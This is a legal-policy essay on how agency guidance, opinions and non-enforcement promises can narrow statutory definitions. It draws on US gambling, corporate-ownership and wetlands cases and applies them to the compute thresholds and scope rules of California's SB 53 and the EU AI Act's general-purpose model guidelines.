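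An opinion can change what a whole industry does. In 2011 the office concluded that the Wire Act, a 1961 law on interstate gambling, applied only to sports betting. Several states then expanded online gambling and lottery sales. In 2018 the office reversed itself. The Justice Department told prosecutors not to pursue people for what they had done in reliance on the earlier opinion, and gave businesses 90 days to adjust. The department respected that reliance, but a federal appeals court finally protected the gambling businesses in 2021 by rejecting the office's new reading of the statute.

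State attorneys general also issue formal opinions. California's issues them at the request of legislators, state agencies and certain other officials, but not private companies. Courts there give the opinions considerable weight but are not bound by them. An opinion on SB 53 would matter more than most because only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties. A developer that the opinion excluded would face little risk of state penalties as long as the office kept the same view.

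### Commission guidelines and the Court of Justice

Article 96 of the AI Act directs the European Commission to write guidelines on implementing the Act. As enacted in 2024, the article lists several subjects for the guidelines, including the definition of an AI system. It does not list the definition of a general-purpose AI model, but the words "in particular" before the list allow guidelines on other subjects. The article gives the Commission no power to amend the definitions.

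The European Commission accepts that its guidelines on general-purpose models are not legally binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. It also says that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, while still assessing each case individually. The commitment on enforcement probably matters most to developers, because the Act makes the Commission the only enforcer of the duties on general-purpose models.

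A national court may still have to interpret the definition, for instance if a company sues its model supplier for withholding documentation. The European Court of Justice's judgment in *Salvatore Grimaldi v Fonds des maladies professionnelles* (1989) explains how the national court should treat the guidelines. Grimaldi had sought compensation from a Belgian fund for an occupational disease, and the tribunal hearing his claim asked what effect two Commission recommendations had. The court held that recommendations do not give individuals enforceable rights, but that national judges must take them into consideration, especially where they supplement binding EU law. It added that judges must check whether a document's content shows an intention to bind, whatever its label.

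*Grimaldi* concerns recommendations, a type of act named in the treaties, rather than guidelines. But the court has not limited the duty to consider recommendations to the Commission's own. Hubkova (2021), a note on a Bulgarian banking case, says the court applied the duty "quite mechanically" to a recommendation from an EU agency. A national judge would probably give the AI guidelines similar consideration, and could ask the Court of Justice to rule if the guidelines seemed wrong.

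Guidelines have a stronger effect on the Commission itself. In *Dansk Rørindustri and Others v Commission of the European Communities* (2005), companies fined for a cartel in heating pipes objected to the Commission's published method for setting fines. The European Court of Justice explained that the Commission limits its own discretion when it publishes rules and announces that it will apply them. If it then departs from them, it may breach general principles of law such as equal treatment and the protection of legitimate expectations, meaning expectations that the Commission's own conduct has justified.

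However, the companies lost on this point. The court held that businesses could not expect the Commission to keep a policy that it had discretion to change. It allowed the new method to apply to earlier infringements because the change was reasonably foreseeable, and it expected professionals to take special care in assessing such risks, with legal advice if necessary. A frontier developer would find it hard to argue that it deserved more lenient treatment than a pipe manufacturer.

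*Dansk Rørindustri* applies most directly to promises about enforcement. The European Commission announced, for example, that until August 2026 its AI Office would treat companies that had signed its code of practice as acting in good faith even if they had not yet fully implemented it. The Commission was choosing how to use its discretion, and it could not easily have gone back on that choice for one company. But whether a model displays "significant generality" is a question of law, on which the Commission has no discretion to depart from the Act. The Court of Justice has also held that a legitimate expectation cannot override a clear provision of EU law. If the guidelines excluded something the Act plainly covers, a provider could resist a fine for past conduct but probably could not claim a lasting exemption.

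### Circulars in India and England

India and the United Kingdom have no frontier AI law like those in Europe and America, but their courts have long dealt with circulars that make a statute less strict.

In the leading Indian case, *Commissioner of Central Excise v. Ratan Melting & Wire Industries* (2008), five judges of the Supreme Court rejected an earlier judgment's suggestion that a tax circular would continue to bind the tax authorities even after the court had interpreted the same words differently. They held that circulars bind the officials who work under them but represent only the government's understanding of the statute. Once the Supreme Court or a High Court has declared the law, its reading prevails, and a circular that contradicts the statute "has really no existence in law".

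The judges were also concerned that if the tax authorities had to follow a generous circular whatever the statute meant, no higher court would ever decide the question, because the authorities could not appeal and the taxpayer would not want to. Even after *Ratan Melting*, a generous circular can operate for years before a suitable case reaches the courts.

In English law, a departmental circular has no legal force unless a statute gives it some. Judges may find official guidance helpful but decide for themselves what an Act means. In *R (A) v Home Secretary* (2021), the UK Supreme Court held that guidance is unlawful if it directs or encourages its readers to break the law. A circular stating that developers could ignore their statutory duties would probably be unlawful under that test.

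English courts let public bodies administer a statute sensibly but not rewrite it. In *Wilkinson* (2005), a widower asked the tax authority for an allowance that Parliament had given only to widows. The House of Lords held that the authority's power to manage the tax system let it make practical concessions but not grant an allowance that Parliament had withheld. By the same reasoning, a regulator could postpone action against small developers while it trained its staff, but it could not permanently exempt a class of models that the Act covered.

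A person who relied on a circular may claim a legitimate expectation only if the statement was clear, unambiguous and free of relevant qualifications. In 2011 several taxpayers lost in the Supreme Court because an official booklet on tax residence did not support their reading clearly enough.

### How an exclusion works in practice

Non-binding guidance can work almost like an exemption when it reads a definition too narrowly. A developer pursued under too wide a reading can ask a court to correct it, but a developer excluded by a narrow reading has no reason to complain, and the enforcer has already announced that it will not act. No court will review the narrow reading unless an outsider finds a way to sue. American courts may also give that reading more weight over time, since under *Skidmore* they favour interpretations that officials adopted early and kept.

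A developer also has some protection if officials later change their minds. Suppose a developer used 8 × 10^25 operations to pre-train a model and update its weights, and another 3 × 10^25 on the model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning. California's Attorney General publishes an opinion that the attempts do not count. The developer releases the model without the transparency report that SB 53 requires. A new Attorney General then withdraws the opinion and sues for penalties.

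The developer would argue that the state had not given it fair notice, which due process requires before the government punishes anyone. Its best precedent is *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973). The company had discharged waste into a river, and the Army Corps of Engineers had long interpreted the relevant statute as covering only discharges that obstructed navigation. The Supreme Court held that the statute had no such limit, but that the company could defend itself by showing that the Corps had misled it. A judge could likewise decide that SB 53 covered the model but refuse to impose a penalty.

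This defence covers only what the developer did while the opinion stood. The developer would have to comply for later releases, and a court could order it to do so. The developer must also show that it relied on the opinion and that relying on it was reasonable, which is harder if the official hedged or the statute is clear. SB 53 names reinforcement learning, so a careful lawyer would have had doubts from the start. Finally, the developer's model must match the one described in the guidance. If its true count without the attempts was 1.05 × 10^26, the opinion would not help.

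One enforcer's view does not necessarily protect a developer from anyone else. SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks and lets them go to court. An employee dismissed by the developer in the example could argue that it was a frontier developer, and the judge would not have to accept the Attorney General's opinion. The Court of Justice took a similar approach in *Expedia* (2012). The Commission had published market-share thresholds below which it would not pursue certain agreements between companies, and the court held that these thresholds did not prevent a national competition authority from pursuing such agreements.

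In the EU, a provider that followed the Commission's guidelines would have a good argument against a fine, because the AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models only for intentional or negligent breaches. Advice from other sources gives less protection. In *Schenker* (2013), the Court of Justice held that companies could not escape a competition fine merely because their lawyers or a national authority had told them their conduct was legal.

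A legislature can also write a statute to protect people who rely on official guidance. The American overtime law in *Perez* shields an employer that followed the responsible official's written interpretation in good faith, even if the official later withdraws it. SB 53 has no such clause. Adding one would be fair to developers, who should not have to guess whether the state will stand by its published guidance. But if the guidance excluded a developer by mistake, the clause would also exempt that developer from penalties for as long as the guidance stood.

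## Recognising the ways a definition is narrowed

Officials seldom say that they are narrowing a law, and when they deny it, they are sometimes right. No frontier AI law has been in force long enough to show how a definition narrows over several years, so the best evidence comes from older American statutes on gambling, company ownership and water pollution.

### Legal advice: the Wire Act

The Wire Act of 1961 makes it a crime for a gambling business to transmit across state lines either bets or information that helps people to place bets "on any sporting event or contest". A second clause bars messages that entitle someone to money as a result of bets, and does not mention sport. The dispute is over whether the words about sport limit only the ban on information or every ban in the sentence.

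Before 2011 the Justice Department took the broader view of the Wire Act. In 2005 its Criminal Division told Illinois that selling lottery tickets online would be illegal if the data passed through another state. Between fiscal years 2005 and 2011 the department won at least 17 convictions over betting unrelated to sport. In December 2009 New York and Illinois asked whether they could sell lottery tickets online to adults within their own borders. The Criminal Division thought the Wire Act prohibited this, but a 2006 law on internet gambling seemed to allow it, so the division asked the department's Office of Legal Counsel to resolve the conflict.

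The Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Wire Act Applies to Non-Sports Gambling* (2011) concluded that the whole Wire Act covered only sports gambling, which also took online poker and casino games out of the Act. This was broader than the question required, since the office could have decided only whether a bet within one state becomes interstate when its data is routed through another. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Justice Department Reverses Stand on Gambling Statute* (2019), the conclusion contradicted a long-held understanding within the Justice Department.

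The office had respectable reasons for its reading. It accepted that the grammar allowed either reading, and chose the one that made the provisions fit together. On the broader reading, Congress would have banned lottery bets over the wires but allowed people to send information that helped others place them. An early draft of the bill had commas that clearly applied the sports limit to both bets and information. The senators who removed the commas gave no sign that they meant to widen the bill, and a Justice Department official had told them at a hearing that it would not cover non-sports gambling.

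The Office of Legal Counsel reversed its earlier opinion in *Reconsidering Whether the Wire Act Applies to Non-Sports Gambling* (2018). It now thought the text was clear, because a phrase at the end of a list normally modifies only the item next to it. It also pointed out that the earlier opinion had stopped prosecutors from bringing cases in which a court might have corrected it. Guidance that wrongly excluded AI developers would go uncorrected for the same reason.

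The 2018 opinion does not explain why the Criminal Division wanted a new answer. The Wall Street Journal's *Justice Department’s Reversal on Online Gambling Tracked Memo From Adelson Lobbyists* reported that a lobbyist for casino owner Sheldon Adelson's company passed a memo with similar arguments to a senior department official in April 2017. The Criminal Division asked for the reconsideration a month later.

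New Hampshire's lottery commission and its supplier, NeoPollard, sued in February 2019. Forty-seven government lotteries had taken in more than $80 billion in 2017, and New Hampshire expected to lose $40 million a year in education funding if it had to leave Powerball and other games it shared with other states. In *NH Lottery Commission v. Rosen* (2021), the First Circuit found that the text did not clearly favour either side. It chose the sports-only reading because the drafting history supported it and the alternative produced odd results.

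The First Circuit's declaration applied only between the government and the two plaintiffs, and the court reversed the part of the lower court's order that had set aside the 2018 opinion. The Washington Legal Foundation's *DOJ Throws in the Towel on Wire Act Interpretation* (2021) treated the department as having given up. But the gaming company IGT still sought its own declaration from a court in Rhode Island, and Brownstein's *Federal Court Clarifies (Sort of) the Wire Act’s Application Beyond Sports Betting* (2022) notes that the judge also limited that declaration to the parties. Other companies can cite the courts' reasoning, but have no order in their own favour.

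If the First Circuit was right, the 2011 opinion clarified the Wire Act rather than narrowing it, because the office chose between meanings the text allowed. From the outside, it still looked just like a narrowing, because officials stopped prosecuting a whole class of conduct even though Congress had not changed the statute.

SB 53's clause on "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" is open to a similar argument. An official could argue that "other" makes "material" apply to the whole list, so that reinforcement learning counts only if it is material. If the official then defined "material" as more than a third of the compute used in the original run, a model with 9 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning would have a total of 9 × 10^25 instead of 1.1 × 10^26, and would fall outside the law. The better reading is that the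 legislature listed fine-tuning and reinforcement learning because it already regarded them as material, but government lawyers have defended less natural readings of the Wire Act.

The comparison is weaker on timing. Nearly ten years passed between the 2011 opinion and the First Circuit's ruling, and the dispute reached that court only because the department had widened its reading and threatened people who could sue. Lotteries changed little in that time, but a frontier model may be out of date within two years, so an opinion that lasted even that long could exempt a model for most of its useful life.

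### Non-enforcement followed by exemption: the Corporate Transparency Act

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021 to make it harder for criminals to hide behind anonymous companies. The Act requires a "reporting company" to tell the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, who owns or controls it. It defines a reporting company as a corporation, limited liability company or similar entity that is either domestic (created by filing a document with a state office) or foreign (formed abroad and registered to do business in the United States).

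The Act exempts more than twenty types of entity, such as banks, and lets the Treasury Secretary exempt further classes by regulation. According to Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, the Secretary must first determine that reports from the class would not serve the public interest and would not be highly useful to national security and law enforcement agencies.

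On 2 March 2025 the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the reporting duty against American citizens or domestic companies, and that it would propose a rule to match. On 26 March, FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) redefined "reporting company" in the regulations to mean only foreign companies. It was an interim final rule, which takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments.

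FinCEN estimated in 2022 that about 32.6 million companies would have to report in the first year. Under the interim rule, it expected only about 12,000 a year, a drop of well over 99%. But the Act still defines domestic companies as reporting companies, so someone who read only the Act would conclude that a new Delaware company had to file.

FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision* (2026) made the exemption permanent on 14 August 2026 and widened it slightly. For example, foreign companies no longer have to name the Americans who filed their registration papers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department was removing a burden on "millions of law-abiding business owners without compromising our national security" (quoted in Bramwell, 2026, *FinCEN Permanently Nixes Beneficial Ownership Reporting*). The headline of PPC Land's *FinCEN drops US ownership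 filings, cutting $9bn a year in compliance costs* indicates the size of that burden.

Bessent's two points roughly match the two conditions in the Act, and the Act doesn't limit how large an exempt class may be. But Congress wrote the Act because anonymous companies are useful to criminals, and a power to make exceptions is an odd basis for exempting almost everyone it covers. On 27 October 2026 the attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia made that argument in a federal court in Oregon. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* reports that they want the court to vacate both rules because, they argue, FinCEN in effect rewrote the statute. The exemption remains in force in the meantime.

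The states are also trying to save the data. The Treasury Department's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced that FinCEN would delete what Americans had already reported. If FinCEN deletes the records before the court rules and the states then win, the reporting duty would be restored and millions of companies would have to file again. Officials who exempted AI developers could do similar damage by discarding the incident reports and risk assessments those developers had already submitted.

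South Korea's grace period for its AI law is also a promise not to enforce, but a milder one, because it is temporary and covers all operators. The Treasury's announcement covered a named class, had no end date and came with a plan to change the definition. A promise like that is much more likely to be the first step in narrowing a definition.

AI officials could narrow a definition as the Treasury did only as far as their powers allow. SB 53 gives nobody a general power to exempt developers, so California's Attorney General could decline to enforce the law but could not lawfully exempt developers from it. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, comes closer to giving such a power, because an official could raise the compute threshold by regulation until the Act covered few developers.

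Bessent's argument about small businesses would apply poorly to frontier AI, since the revenue tests in the state AI laws already spare small companies the heavier duties. An agency also cannot exempt 32 million companies without attracting attention, but only a handful of companies train the largest models, so exempting two of them could remove much of what the law was meant to cover and might look like a technical adjustment.

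### A field memorandum: protected wetlands

The Clean Water Act of 1972 protects "navigable waters", which it defines as "the waters of the United States". A landowner generally needs a federal permit to fill in a protected wetland, but this definition does not settle which wetlands are protected. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a wetland is protected only if it has a "continuous surface connection" to a relatively permanent body of water, so that it is difficult to tell where the water ends and the wetland begins. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Army, which jointly run the permit system, added "continuous surface connection" to their regulations in EPA's *Amendments to the "Revised Definition of 'Waters of the United States'"* (2023), but did not define it.

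On 12 March 2025, the US Environmental Protection Agency and the Army Corps of Engineers issued a joint memorandum to field staff interpreting "continuous surface connection", a phrase used to decide whether the Clean Water Act protects a wetland. Under earlier guidance, staff could find a connection where a ditch, pipe or culvert joined a wetland to a river, even if the link was not a protected water. The memorandum withdrew that approach and required the wetland to touch the river or other protected water. A marsh 100 metres from a river, joined to it by a culvert, could therefore lose protection without any change to the statute or the regulations.

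The EPA presented the memorandum as guidance consistent with *Sackett*. On the same day, the two agencies announced six listening sessions and a 30-day period for public recommendations on the wider definition, so field staff had their instructions before the public could comment.

The agencies had a good argument. A river is easy to tell from a marsh at the other end of a pipe, and the Fifth Circuit had ruled in *Lewis v. United States* (2023) that a link running for miles through roadside ditches and a culvert was not enough. The counterargument is that a connection is not the same as contact, and that water can flow continuously along a ditch. On balance, the memorandum looks more like a clarification than a narrowing.

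In November 2025 the agencies went further, proposing in the Federal Register's *Updated Definition of Waters of the United States* (2025) that a wetland must both touch a protected water and have surface water of its own at least during the wet season. A marsh that touches a protected water but has only waterlogged soil, with no standing water, would not qualify. The EPA had defended the memorandum mainly as a reading of the Court's judgment, but it justified this proposal on policy grounds, as a way to cut red tape and make permits more predictable.

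In September 2026 the agencies published a supplement with stricter options. Pierce Atwood's *EPA Proposes to Further Scale Back Federal Jurisdiction Over WOTUS* describes one that would replace the wet-season test with a requirement that a body of water be at least "perennial". A stream that flows for only part of the year would lose protection, as would a marsh that touches nothing else. For wetlands, an alternative in an EPA fact sheet (2026) would return to testing whether anyone can easily see where the water ends, and would delete the definition of "adjacent". The agencies planned to issue a final rule after a 30-day comment period.

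Readers can underestimate these changes if they compare each document only with the one before. The engineering firm Kimley-Horn's guide *What’s New for US Wetlands after the Continuous Surface Connection Clarification* describes the memorandum as a clarification and the November proposal as a rule that would "codify" the term. The proposal would codify the requirement to touch, but it would also add the condition about surface water.

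The agencies published the memorandum without a count of the wetlands it affected. Officials usually have to analyse the effects of a major rule, and the EPA's September supplement (2026) includes an economic analysis that covers the wetland test. Guidance to staff is generally exempt from that requirement. An AI regulator could likewise change its reading of a definition through guidance, without estimating how many models the definition would no longer cover.

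AI laws have the same layers, with officials interpreting phrases from earlier interpretations. However, these laws are too new to have a judgment like *Sackett* behind them, so an AI regulator that narrowed its definition would find it harder to claim that it was only obeying a court. Outsiders would also find the change harder to detect. Neighbours can see a marsh being filled in, and the Army Corps of Engineers publishes its formal decisions on individual sites, but a developer that concludes from new guidance that its model is not covered need not tell anyone.

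### A checklist for new guidance

Five kinds of change are worth looking for in any official document about a definition. The AI examples are invented.

| Route | How it shows | Example from the three cases | What it could look like in an AI law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictive reading | Officials apply a limiting phrase to words that the statute does not clearly limit | The words about sport applied to the whole Wire Act | Reinforcement learning counts only if it is "material" |
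| Added condition | The guidance has an "and" that the statute does not | A wetland must touch the water and have surface water of its own | A foundation model must pass 10^26 operations and rank among the ten best on a benchmark |
| Proxy treated as the test | An indicator decides every case, and officials stop asking the original question | Touching the river stands in for being hard to tell apart from it | A model just below a compute figure is never "general", whatever it can do |
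| Exemption | A class that the statute names disappears from the regulations or guidance | Domestic companies | Developers that release their weights openly are not "frontier developers" |
| Non-enforcement promise | Officials say they will not act against a class, and give no end date | The Treasury's announcement of 2 March 2025 | An attorney general will not pursue developers that have signed a voluntary code |

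Treating a proxy as the test is the hardest of these to spot, because a proxy often starts as a sensible aid, as the MTOPS rating for computer exports did. If the guidance lets officials depart from the proxy but nobody can point to a case where they did, they are probably treating it as the test.

The wording of a non-enforcement promise also matters. When the Justice Department gave gambling businesses 90 days to adjust to its new reading of the Act, it wrote in its memorandum that this was "not a safe harbor". The department extended the period several times, eventually to December 2020, but never suggested that the new reading did not cover those businesses. A promise with no deadline and no such warning is closer to an exemption.

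A reader can use the checklist by applying first the statute and then the guidance to a particular model. If the statute covers the model but the guidance does not, the passage that excludes it is the one to examine. The comparison should always start from the statute, because guidance often builds on earlier guidance that had already narrowed the definition.

A match with the checklist does not prove that officials have done anything wrong, as the Wire Act shows. The best guide to whether they have is the reasons they give. The Office of Legal Counsel argued in 2011 from the statute's structure and drafting history, and a court could test that argument and agree with it. The Treasury's final rule relies on a power that Congress gave it, so the court in Oregon must decide whether the department stayed within that power. Suspicion should be greatest when officials with no power to make exemptions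 defend an exclusion only by saying that the law is burdensome, because even if they are right, only the legislature can remove the burden.

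## Reading the European Commission's guidelines for narrowing

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) came out on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties they interpret began to apply. BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025) records their formal adoption that November. Because the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, a developer whose model falls outside them is unlikely to face enforcement.

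The version of the guidelines is worth checking before a close reading. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates them to 18 July 2026 in one passage and 28 April 2026 in another. Both dates look like mistakes, because the law firm describes the same 10^23 criterion, and the European Commission's download page still offered the July 2025 text in late August 2026.

Besides the Act itself, the most useful text to compare the guidelines with is the April 2025 draft in the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final text, noted an "interesting evolution" in the Commission's position. Between the two versions, the Commission invited public comments, consulted the member states and took advice from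 a pool of experts. However, it explained only one of the changes below in the final text.

| Question | AI Act | April 2025 draft | July 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| When is a model general-purpose? | When it displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks | Presumption above 10^22 FLOP, if it generates text or images | Indicative criterion of more than 10^23 FLOP, if it generates language, or images or video from text |
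| When does a downstream modifier take on the ordinary duties? | No figure | Above about 3 × 10^21 FLOP | Above a third of the original model's compute |
| When does a downstream modifier take on the systemic-risk duties? | No figure | Above about 3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original has systemic risk; otherwise, if the combined total passes 10^25 | Above a third of the original's compute, if the original has systemic risk or the combined total passes 10^25 |
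| When does further training by the same company create a new model? | No figure | Above the same fixed figures as for modifiers | Only with a new large pre-training run |
| Does internal use count as placing a model on the market? | Not in the articles, though recital 97 implies that some of it does | Not listed | Yes, if it is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights |

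### The compute criterion for general-purpose models

In paragraph 17 of the guidelines, the European Commission added a compute figure and a list of the kinds of output a model must produce, neither of which appears in Article 3(63) of the Act. In that list, "language" covers speech as well as text.

The Commission started from recital 98. Recitals are numbered explanations at the front of an EU law that guide its interpretation but are not binding. Under recital 98, models with at least a billion parameters, trained on "a large amount of data" using self-supervision at scale, should count as general. In self-supervision, a model learns by predicting parts of its training data, so nobody has to label the data by hand. The recital does not define "a large amount of data". The Commission chose to measure compute because it combines the number of parameters and the amount of data in one figure,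 which providers can estimate fairly easily.

In April, the AI Office proposed a threshold of 10^22 operations after looking at four models with between one and four billion parameters, whose training took from 3 × 10^21 to 1.2 × 10^23 operations. The final guidelines list eight reference models, whose training took from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 operations. The European Commission explains in footnote 4 that the smaller models in the draft came from academic groups and other non-commercial developers who trained them only for research, and so were "unrepresentative of models that should be in scope".

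That explanation does not quite match the two lists. Three of the draft's four models were below 10^23, but the Commission removed only two of them. The third, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, is still the first example in the final annex.

The footnote also mixes up whether a model is general with whether its developer is commercial. A model's generality depends on what it can do, not on who trained it. Non-commercial developers can already argue separately that they fall outside the Act, because it applies to a model only once someone supplies it "in the course of a commercial activity". Raising the compute figure to exclude them also excludes any company that sells a model of the same size. The Commission's best defence is that it was trying to work out how much data counts as "large" in practice, and that looking at models on sale is a sensible way to do so.

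Training a model with one billion parameters on five trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^9 × (5 × 10^12), or 3 × 10^22, operations, which is above the draft figure and below the final one. To reach 10^23, a model of that size would need about 17 trillion tokens, compared with 1.7 trillion under the draft. For a model at the recital's minimum size, the Commission has in effect interpreted "a large amount of data" to mean 17 trillion tokens, though five trillion seems large too. The figure could also rise, because the Commission describes 10^23 as typical "as of the time of writing". If companies start training small models on even more data, the same reasoning would support a higher figure, although the models it then excluded would be no less capable.

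Paragraph 20 limits the criterion's effect by allowing exceptions. A model that meets the criterion is exceptionally not general-purpose if it lacks significant generality, and a model that fails it is exceptionally general-purpose if it has significant generality. But the Commission only gives examples of exclusions. It describes six kinds of model that meet the criterion but fall outside the definition because they can only transcribe speech, produce speech, sharpen images, repair images, write music or make sound effects. The April draft also had an example of a model that failed the criterion but was covered, a speech model that performed as well as text models on benchmarks, but it became redundant when the Commission added speech to the criterion.

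The list of outputs is wider than the draft's in some ways, with speech and video added. The AI Office had suggested that a model trained only on code could fall outside the definition because coding was a narrow set of tasks. The Commission dropped that example and noted that "text" includes code, which is relevant to concerns about cyberattacks.

However, a model that generates none of the listed outputs is now outside the definition by default, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. A model trained on DNA sequences with 10^24 operations would be covered only through the exception in paragraph 20. By contrast, President Biden's 2023 order set a lower threshold for biological models. The Commission may still be right about DNA models, which are probably not general in the Act's sense. A model that controlled a robot and could do hundreds of household and factory jobs would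 be a harder case, because Article 3(63) is about the range of tasks a model can do, not the form of its output. *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), an earlier set of questions and answers from the European Commission, accepted that a model with a single type of output could be general if that type was flexible enough.

Using compute and a list of outputs clarifies the Act, since officials had to give "significant generality" some practical meaning. Raising the compute threshold from 10^22 to 10^23 operations is better described as a mild narrowing, because it excludes billion-parameter models that recital 98 seems to include, and the Commission's reason for it has little to do with generality. The consequences are modest. The provider of a model trained with 3 × 10^22 operations no longer has to document the model, adopt a copyright policy or publish a summary of the training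 data, which mainly hurts copyright holders and businesses that build on the model. A smaller company spared this paperwork might reasonably think the Commission got it right.

### Companies that modify someone else's model

The Act does not specify when a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider. Recital 97 says only that models may be "modified or fine-tuned into new models". The European Commission reads this as covering modifications that significantly change a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

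The formula of six operations per parameter per token shows how high this line is. If the original developer trained a dense model with P parameters on D tokens, a modification that uses another d tokens passes the line when

6 × P × d > (6 × P × D) / 3, or d > D / 3

The number of parameters cancels out, so a modifier meets the threshold if it used more than a third as much data as the original developer. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that means more than five trillion. Few companies fine-tune on nearly that much data. The Commission accepts that few modifications may meet the threshold at present, and says in its FAQ that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

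A relative threshold makes sense for the ordinary duties, most of which concern documentation and training data. A company that adds 1% more data has little new to report, and the Commission wanted to treat people who modify large models the same as people who modify small ones. A relative threshold makes less sense for systemic risk, which depends on what the extra training teaches the model. A developer can use a tiny fraction of a model's original training compute to train it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

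The effect is largest for the biggest models. If the original model took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, the threshold for modifications is 2 × 10^25, so a company that modifies it with 1.5 × 10^25 does not become a provider. If the company had used the same amount to train a new model from scratch, it would have passed the 10^25 threshold and had to notify the Commission. It has no such duty when it modifies the original, although the original is more capable than the new model would have been and the modified version probably is too.

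Oddly, the rule can also make a company a provider only because it cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute. In that case, the Commission sets the cutoff at a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk. The company in the example would exceed that cutoff. If the original developer then told it the true figure, the cutoff would rise sixfold and the company would no longer be a provider. A modifier therefore has a good reason to estimate the original's compute, and to choose a high estimate.

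The more serious gap concerns original models trained with just under 10^25 FLOP. The AI Office proposed applying the systemic-risk duties to anyone whose modification took the combined compute over that threshold, if they knew or should have known how much compute the original model had used. It reasoned, convincingly, that nobody would have assessed the original model for systemic risk. The Commission left this rule out of the final text without explaining why.

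| Original model | Modification | April draft | July guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^25, known | 1.5 × 10^25 | Systemic-risk duties | No duties |
| 6 × 10^25, unknown to the modifier | 1.5 × 10^25 | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties |
| 8 × 10^24, known | 2.5 × 10^24 | Systemic-risk duties | No duties |
| 8 × 10^24, known | 3 × 10^24 | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties |

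In the last two rows, the modified models total 1.05 × 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^25, both above 10^25. The modifier in the last row passes the one-third threshold, so it becomes a provider and has to count the compute behind the weights it reused. The modifier in the row above does not, so no company is responsible for assessing a model that Article 51 presumes to have high-impact capabilities. This gap exists for original models between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25, because adding a third to anything smaller would not bring the total above 10^25. The Commission could try to designate such a model, but it would first have to decide that the modifier was its provider.

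Companies often fine-tune a model through its developer's online service and never hold the weights. The European Commission treats control of the weights as an important factor in deciding who counts as the modifier, so the modification may count as the original developer's work. The Commission does not address a company that retrains the same model in several rounds, each below the one-third threshold. The company could argue that each round is a separate modification, so the guidelines would be stronger if they required it to add the rounds together.

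For the ordinary duties, the one-third rule clarifies the Act by filling a gap, and it protects small companies from pointless paperwork. For the systemic-risk duties, it narrows the Act, since it leaves some models above the statutory threshold with nobody to carry out the assessment. Dropping these duties isn't justified by the supporting argument that serious downstream changes are rare, even though the AI Office assumed in April 2025 that no existing modification significantly changed systemic risk. The guidelines also have no equivalent of paragraph 20 for modifiers, although the word "indicative" leaves the Commission some room to depart from the threshold. In its FAQ, the Commission writes that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they pass one third, which suggests that it is already treating the indicator as the test.

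### Arguing a model out of the top tier

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 operations. Companies plan their compute in advance, so a provider can learn this before training starts. Under Article 52(2), the provider may argue in its notification that "exceptionally" the model does not present systemic risks "due to its specific characteristics". The Commission did not discuss these arguments in its April draft but devotes ten paragraphs to them in the final guidelines.

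The provider can try to show that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. It should submit benchmark results, or forecasts if training is not finished, and the Commission strongly advises adding details such as the model's architecture, training data and expected use of tools. The evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The systemic-risk duties continue to apply while the Commission decides. If the Commission intends to reject the provider's case, it must first send the provider a draft decision and hear its response. If the Commission accepts the case, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later on other grounds.

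High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Commission compares a model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, so the required level can change. It also considers how far the model's compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations.

Suppose a company finishes training a model at the end of 2026 using 2.1 × 10^25 operations, Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4. In 2023 that model would have been at the frontier. But the company could point out that xAI used about 22 times as much compute for Grok-3, and that its own model is far behind the leaders on benchmarks. It would have a strong case for leaving the top tier, even if the model could do everything that worried legislators in 2023.

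Timing can also cause unequal treatment. Providers present these arguments with their notification, and the guidelines describe a later reassessment only for models that the Commission has designated. A company that notified a model in 2025 could therefore remain in the top tier, while a competitor with an equally capable model leaves it in 2027.

The definitions firmly support the Commission's reading, since the Act measures high-impact capabilities against the most advanced models and defines systemic risk as specific to those capabilities. But the reading fits Article 52(2) less well, because falling behind newer models is not a specific characteristic of a model and eventually happens to all of them. As more models pass 10^25, many will be well behind the leaders, and if most of their providers successfully argue that this qualifies them for the exception, exceptions will become the norm.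 For now the passage clarifies the definition, but the Commission could use it to narrow the definition through a series of individual decisions, without amending the Act or the guidelines.

That outcome would let a small office concentrate on the models most likely to have new and dangerous abilities. But, as with any relative standard, the models that no longer qualify would be no safer than before. If the Commission thinks the 10^25 threshold now covers too many models, raising it by delegated act would be more transparent.

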